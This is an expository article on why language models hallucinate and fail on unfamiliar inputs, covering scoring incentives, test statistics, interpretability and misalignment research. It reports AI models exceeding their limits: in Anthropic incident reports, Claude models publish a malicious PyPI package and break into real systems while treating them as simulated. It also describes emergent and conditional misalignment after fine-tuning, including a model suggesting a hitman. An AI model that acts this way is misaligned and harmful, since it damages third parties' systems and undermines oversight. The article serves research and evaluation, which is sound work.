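The bound is informative only if $\delta$ is small. Ordinary training tends to make it small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration over meanings. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the training loss changes when the probabilities of all statements above the threshold are scaled up or down together, so $\delta$ must be zero at a minimum of the loss.

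### Facts that appear once

The theorem leads to a forecast for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The forecast uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If we remove one statement at random from a large collection of statements about people's birthdays, the chance that the rest never mention that person equals the share of singletons, which are statements about people who appear only once in the collection. The next new statement should have about the same chance of being about someone not yet in the collection.

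Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$ the share that are singletons, not counting replies of "I don't know" as statements of a fact. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The step from the first theorem to this one rests on a simple observation. The training data contain no information about the birthdays they leave out, so the proof can treat those dates as chosen at random after training has finished. No classifier can then do better than chance on them.

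Suppose 20% of the examples are singletons. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is 0.5%. The third term depends on the size of the collection.

| Training examples | Third term | Lowest possible error rate if $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The headline result, that 20% singletons means at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore an approximation for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. They construct a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% given 100 million examples. It memorises every birthday in the training data. For other people, it answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training data, and otherwise picks a random date.

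The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 20 million statements concern people who appear once, and the other 80 million concern 8 million people who appear ten times each, then the people who appear once make up 71% of everyone mentioned. The forecast is still about 20%, because the theory assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training data mention them. The errors fall on people who are missing from the data. A model can memorise the birthdays of people who appear once, and their share of the statements only helps to estimate how often users will ask about the missing people.

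A consistency check would catch these errors. If the constructed model guesses at random, ten samples give ten different dates 88% of the time.

### Where the bound stops

The bound applies to base models that fit their training data. Assistants are trained further, which can make them fit that data less well. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a plot from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A large $\delta$ makes the bound weak or uninformative, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

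A model that always replies "I don't know" shows how to escape the bound. It makes no errors. But all its output is above the threshold, whereas the training text contains that reply only rarely, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a more useful program could also avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and declining everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. (A separate argument, which uses a diagonal construction, holds that every model must err on some input.)

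The theory also doesn't account for every hallucination. Kalai, in *When calibration goes awry*, notes that the singleton estimate is small for references to academic papers, presumably because most papers in the training data appear there several times. Yet models were notorious for inventing references, so those errors must have a cause other than the scarcity of the facts.

One possible cause is a model too weak for the task, however much data it has. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after each. If the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong half the time.

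DeepSeek-V3's answers about the letters in "DEEPSEEK" seem to be a modern case. In ten trials, it answered that the word has 2 or 3 Ds. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spells out the word and correctly finds one D.

Some of the theory's simplifying assumptions make it too optimistic. Real training text contains errors that models copy, and users' questions differ from those in the training data. Both should push the error rate above the bound.

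### How scoring rewards guessing

Abstaining avoids errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers compete on give them a reason to train models that guess. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

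They propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper's text gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

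| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.00 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer only when its expected score is positive. Without a penalty, even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, which the table rounds to zero.

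The bank can work out a threshold from its own costs. If passing a customer to a member of staff costs £5 and a wrong answer costs £100 in compensation, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. That corresponds to a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer, which is much harsher than in most exams.

The claim about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it by training one model under two scoring rules. The best evidence is in OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, which compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

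| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, but far worse when each wrong answer loses 1 point. OpenAI still released the more cautious model, so accuracy leaderboards don't force a developer to build a model that guesses.

A penalty discourages an error only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong. If the model assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer and repeats it on every run, answering still looks better than abstaining under a penalty of 9 or even 19. Better scoring should therefore reduce arbitrary guesses much more than self-consistent errors.

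### Whether the benchmarks have changed

Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the mainstream benchmarks because they thought separate hallucination tests would carry too little weight. This has partly happened. In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the firm then added it to version 4.0 of its main index and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. Another of the firm's tests, which covers legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

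Older evaluation practices are still in use. Artificial Analysis still lists GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, both of which draw on benchmarks among the nine. In a May 2026 talk about the same research, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2026), one of the paper's authors, still said that current evaluation procedures reward guesses. Vempala now calls the proposed tests "open rubric" evaluations because they state the penalty in advance.

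### Rates for models of 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) has hard questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering pays whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

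It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that 22% of its answers were wrong and 10% were partial or missing, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that about 59% of its answers were right, 5% were wrong and 37% were partial or missing. Fable answered more questions correctly, but it was also over four times as likely to give a wrong answer.

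Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was at most 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and gave no full answer to at least about half. In an earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, and it presumably declined nearly all of them.

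These rates apply to difficult questions and would greatly overstate the rates for everyday ones. Version 1.1, from October 2026, also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best models have improved a great deal since the launch in November 2025, when they scored only slightly above zero. There is little sign that they improved by memorising published questions, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

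Developers' documents show similar trade-offs. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, was more cautious on a 12-language test with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's creators collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, cites Anthropic's card as showing that 12.1% of the model's answers were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure", which leaves about a third right.

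A developer's score is harder to interpret when the test is private. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that OpenAI doesn't always explain its evaluations properly in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The article gives OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark as an example. It also quotes a disclaimer that the published scores are the highest at any effort setting, so a company that runs the model at a cheaper setting may see worse results.

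### What documents and search change

The bank can put its terms in the prompt, or let the assistant search a set of documents before answering, instead of relying on the model's training data. The limit from singletons no longer applies to a fact that was missing from the training data once that fact is supplied this way. Search seems to reduce errors. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) quotes OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 10.9% hallucinations, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the rate for GPT-5.2 fell further with web browsing.

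Kalai and colleagues give several reasons why errors remain. A search may find nothing useful, and a model trained under all-or-nothing scoring has the same incentive to guess as before. A model that has the right document can still make mistakes in reasoning. It can read that the charge is 1% and still tell a customer that withdrawing £10,000 will cost £10 instead of £100. The question may also be ambiguous. If a customer has two fixed deposits with different charges and asks about "my deposit", the bank's terms can't show which one she means.

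Documents can also turn a varying error into a repeated one. Suppose the bank raises its charge from 1% to 1.5% but leaves the old page in the assistant's files. If the search always returns that page, the assistant will answer 1% on every run and quote the page correctly. A consistency check will find no disagreement, and a program that compares the answer with its source will find that they match. The answer will stay wrong until someone at the bank replaces the page.

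## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Replacing an outdated page corrects the answers to questions the bank already knows about, but customers also send requests that nobody at the bank, or at the company that trained the model, has thought of. The training distribution is the probability of each possible input appearing in training. An off-distribution input is one that this distribution would rarely or never produce.

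A photograph of a horse is clearly off-distribution for a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. The boundary is much harder to draw for a language model because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, its training text covers so much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets a clear case by using TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. A model trained only on these stories has seen essentially no typos, so researchers can add typos to the stories and know that the result is unlike the training data, with more certainty than anyone could have for a commercial chatbot.

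Broad training also makes good test results ambiguous. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, yet still fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or some hidden assumption changes.

An input can be new in its topic, as when a customer asks about a law that parliament passed last week. It can also combine familiar things in a new way. The assistant may handle joint accounts, moves abroad and divorces correctly one at a time, but fail for a customer who has all three. Sometimes the situation changes while the words stay the same. If the bank tested its assistant as a chat window and then lets it move money, "Please close my deposit" becomes an order that the assistant can carry out. (A rewording of a familiar question is a much milder change than any of these.)

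Someone may also choose the input to make the assistant fail, for example by pasting in a fake memo that waives all charges. A low failure rate in ordinary traffic offers little protection against such attacks, often called jailbreaks, because an attacker can send the rare input as often as they like.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the bank caps its 1% charge at £500, and an engineer trains a model on 10,000 past withdrawals, none above £50,000. The rules "1%" and "1%, up to £500" give the same charge for every example, and for every test the engineer draws from the same records. For a withdrawal of £80,000, the first gives £800 and the second £500.

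Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that neural networks are generally in this position. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but some solve the problem in quite different ways and so give different answers on other inputs. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. The bank's two example bills posed a similar problem, since several lists of fees fitted both. An engineer could write down those lists and compare them, but nobody can list all the rules a large network might have learned.

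A single test at £80,000 would distinguish the two rules, but the engineer has to think of running it, and a real model could depart from the intended rule on many other inputs.

A few large withdrawals in the training data may not be enough either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. It describes Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. With $n$ training examples, the solution that comes out ahead is roughly the one with the lowest value of

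$$n\,\ell(w) + \lambda(w)\ln n,$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the average loss of solution $w$ and $\lambda(w)$ measures its complexity. Suppose that ignoring the £500 limit raises the average loss by only 0.001, because large withdrawals are rare, but lowers the complexity by 10. The simpler, wrong rule then stays ahead while $0.001\,n$ is less than $10 \ln n$, which is true up to about 117,000 examples.

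Developers train models by adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, not by Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that this process tends towards solutions similar to those Bayesian inference would favour. If it does, a model can learn a wrong rule even from data that contain evidence against that rule.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose the bank's staff draw 3,000 requests at random from customer traffic, and the assistant answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

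$$p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

The staff can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 wrong answers in a million uses.

| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
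| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The trials must be independent. If the staff write 150 versions of each of 20 questions, and the assistant gets all versions of a question either right or wrong, they have only 20 independent trials. Zero failures would then show only that the failure rate is below 14%.

The bound also holds only for requests from the same source as the test requests. Suppose the assistant always fails on requests from the executors of a dead customer's estate, which make up one request in 100,000. A test of 3,000 requests has a 97% chance of including none of them. If the bank then takes over a firm that manages estates, and such requests rise to 5% of traffic, the failure rate rises from 0.001% to 5%.

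A bound on the failure rate can remain useful after a small change in traffic. If no request becomes more than $K$ times as common as before, the failure rate can grow at most $K$-fold. In this example $K$ is 5,000, so the old bound of 0.1% becomes 500%, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100%. An attacker who repeatedly sends one rare request can make $K$ even larger.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

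Some failures would be unacceptable even once, but running millions of tests to find them is expensive. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate the probability of an output that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

They used three small language models with greedy decoding, so the input was the only source of randomness. They defined eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and chose output tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

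The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, where the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ the model's output and $t$ the target token, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the output is the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs that trigger the target output make up one in ten million draws from $p$ but one in 100 from $q$, and each is 100,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. About 655 of the 65,536 runs will then produce the target output. Each of those runs is weighted by 1/100,000, so the estimate is about one in ten million.

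The program constructs $q$ by calculating how much each token change would raise the target's logit. One version adjusts each position separately. A second moves through possible inputs one token at a time and can detect the combined effects of tokens. The first, simpler version worked better on the smaller models, and the second worked better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, which may be very hard. Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, avoids this search. One version records the model's internal activity just before the logits for each sampled input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples would give about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the target output. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but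 more accurate than ordinary sampling.

They give an example of why such methods might still be worth developing. Nobody can feasibly find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 return a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest targets, the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. Recombining the parts tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The paper instead breaks the probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine steps, with one in ten of the remaining inputs passing each step. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate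 a one-in-ten chance.

All these methods need an exact description of the inputs, which the bank does not have for next year's customers. Wu and Hilton suggest using a very broad distribution that gives some probability, however small, to anything the model might meet in use. If this distribution gave every request at least a millionth of its probability in use, a failure rate of one in a trillion under the broad distribution would guarantee a rate of at most one in a million in use. Their experiments fall far short of this, stopping at one in a billion for single tokens from models with at most four layers, while the bank needs to know about whole answers.

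### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as intended.

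Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also behaved differently on questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers sampled answers to eight selected questions and had another model score them for harm. Of the fine-tuned model's answers, 20% were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

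A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did not show it either, nor did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The models that did show the effect gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, which resembled their training data.

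Later studies found that the effect varies a great deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the same subject area as the training data. Their scale runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. (The extremes may mislead. Ministral also lost some general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen's unusual architecture.)

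*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the answers in the two training sets differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

The original eight questions were enough to reveal the problem in the fine-tuned GPT-4o, so a short test could have found it before anyone used the model. But there was little reason to ask a model about marriage after training it on code, and Betley and colleagues say the result surprised even researchers in the field. The same questions do not always reveal the problem. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers to these questions was 0.00, although the score for discrimination rose by 0.18.

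Attempts to repair a model can make testing harder. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common remedies, including mixing the bad examples with good ones. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data. Qureshi's summary of an interview about this research describes a model trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal ones. It behaved normally until a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had no reason to try such a prompt.

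Some of the pattern is predictable before fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran the original models on the planned training examples and on 822 other prompts, and measured how far the models' internal activity on each prompt was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because they chose the layer of each network where it worked best and averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could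 predict alignment scores afterwards.

A developer could use these distances to decide which prompts to test first. The distances would not show whether the fine-tuning will cause misalignment at all, since the developer could calculate them for a harmless dataset too.

### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models with access to the internet.

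| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down. | Part of a replica of the internet, until it came across a real company's name |
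| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and changed user records at a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by mistake, tried to abandon the task but could not, and took control of an outside machine. | Part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 could identify the evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real at only 1% of steps. A test made up of isolated questions would therefore have been misleadingly reassuring.

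Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing what it had seen. When Anthropic added stronger evidence that the system was real, just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the extra evidence. It stopped pursuing the original upload only when it saw a line of output stating outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it went on to look for a simulated way to upload the package.

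The internal research model stopped its attack after it came across the real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the apparent good judgement in the original run was not typical.

Anthropic says it did not anticipate these incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Afterwards it built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 82%, three runs of such an exercise before release would have had a better than 99% chance of showing the problem.

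Running the existing tests more times would have been much less efficient. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Someone who read 3,000 of the runs at random would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

There had been some warning signs. Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in earlier models, including one that improperly searched for users' passwords. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released the other version, which users were likely to find more helpful. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the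 practice tasks a mistake.

In reruns with Opus 4.7, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model touched the system from 69% to 23%, and in most of the runs where it still did, it only read data. A direct instruction that access was prohibited reduced the share to zero. Making the target look more realistic would not have been a useful test, because the model already described it as real. A tester who varied permission and realism separately could have found that permission was the important factor.

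In the new exercise, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the environment as fake. The 33% figure for Mythos 5.1 may therefore overstate or understate what it would do on the real internet, and testing this directly would put other people's systems at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

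## Predicting outputs from a model's internal workings

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, might let an engineer predict behaviour on inputs nobody has thought to test. The model described earlier was trained on 10,000 past withdrawals, none large enough for the charge to reach the bank's £500 cap. An engineer who could follow the model's arithmetic could look for a step that limits the charge to £500. If there were no such step, the engineer would know, before any customer withdrew more than £50,000, that the model would overcharge for every such withdrawal.

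### One output or every output of a kind

This requires an explanation that covers all large withdrawals, but most published explanations cover one input at a time. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this point in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A "circuit" is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out a task. To find the circuit for addition, researchers trace how the model adds 17 and 54, then another pair, and hope that the traces generalize. McGrath thinks an account of the circuit should cover any two numbers. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a few traces can't guarantee that the model handles the others the same way.

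McGrath proposes to solve this by studying the shapes that related concepts form inside a model. Suppose a model represents numbers as points along a helix. A feature (a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept) might represent "about 5", responding strongly to 5, less to 4 and 6, and hardly at all to 9. A list of such features describes the helix one small section at a time. A description of the whole curve, and of how each layer transforms it into a new one, would cover every number at once.

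An explanation can be exact and still cover only one input, as Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, shows. Every operation in many open language models has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ itself depends on the input $x$. Golden runs a model on a text, freezes each $A$ at the value it took, and multiplies the frozen matrices together. The whole computation then reduces to one matrix per token:

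$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the vector that represents token $i$ of that text, $J_i^+$ is the combined matrix for that token, and $y^*$ is the vector from which the model computes its logits. The sum reproduced the real output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

One function inside these models shows why the result does not carry over to other texts. It multiplies a number $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$, a factor that varies with $x$ and is 0.88 when $x$ is 2. Freezing the factor at that value gives the rule "multiply by 0.88" for every $x$.

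| Input | True output | Rule frozen at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2.1 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

The rule is exact at 2, slightly wrong at 2.1 and badly wrong further away. Golden likewise reports that the matrices for one text are not accurate even for texts close to it. The matrices can help show which words of a prompt drove an answer, which would be useful when a customer complains. But the engineer has to run the model on a text to obtain its matrices, so the engineer can't use them to forecast the answer.

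### A circuit for familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism that applies to more than one prompt. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a substitute model that replaces the original's neurons (the individual units in some of its layers) with 30 million features. Few features are active at once, and researchers label each by reading the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the software graphs which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

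The substitute doesn't fully reproduce the original model, so the graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. The substitute also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by turning features up or down in the original model.

Claude had no information about the name Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it apologised that it could find no record of him. The graph suggests that Claude declines to answer by default. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, and "unknown name" features, which respond to names in general, activate the group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied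 "Basketball".

Two questions about research papers show the same circuit working and failing.

| Question | "Known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strongly active | Correct answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher | Inactive | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a famous one | Weakly active | Named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write |

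The circuit seems to respond to the familiarity of the name, which is a poor indicator of whether the model has learned the particular fact. This may help explain the invented references that Kalai could not attribute to rare facts. A model can have learned a lot about an author but be unable to match the author to a paper. Once the familiar name switches off the default, the model produces a plausible title.

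The interventions mostly agreed with this account:

- Turning up the "known" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess.
- Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".
- Turning them up in the Batson prompt made the model invent an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the change.
- Turning them down substantially in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline.

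Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, which did not fit this explanation. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) independently supports the part they did find. Using a different method of extracting features, it found directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish known from unknown athletes, films and other entities. Pushing the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

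An engineer at the bank who knows about the circuit could use it to choose test questions before any customer asks them. One such question is what a well-known rival charges for early withdrawal, because the rival's name will be familiar to the model even if the model has never seen the current charge. The engineer can't use the circuit to predict how often the assistant will invent a charge, or which figure it will give. Lindsey and colleagues also don't guarantee that the mechanism operates beyond the cases they studied.

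### Training with a probe as the judge

Goodfire wants to use this kind of knowledge to control what models learn, an approach it calls intentional design. Its first demonstration targets hallucination. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, with probes (small classifiers of its internal activity) as the source of reward. The method has four steps:

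1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, picks out the factual claims in a set of long answers and labels each one as supported or not. The researchers train one probe on Gemma's internal activity to locate claims and another to estimate the chance that a claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the software shows it to the model in a separate context. The model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
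3. Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. The frozen copy also grades the response for legibility and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these scores.

In use, the first pair of probes monitors the model as it writes, and the software inserts the best of 32 attempted responses into the text. The system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted, and 13 from responses that fixed or withdrew a claim. The other 35 came from a side effect in which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of its answer after a correction appeared in the text.

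The original model got much of the benefit without the training. With the same monitoring and with corrections inserted into its text, it achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved when its corrections were kept outside the text.

Making fewer claims explains little of the drop in false claims. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own and 59.1 with corrections inserted, compared with 63.6 for the original. Its scores on standard benchmarks were similar to the original's, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points.

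In one test, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were hallucinations, but it flagged only 56% of all hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. A bank that relied on this system would still send customers many false statements and occasionally retract true ones.

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes also extract information that the model's self-grading misses. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each hallucination, then chose among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own work from 1 to 10. Responses chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

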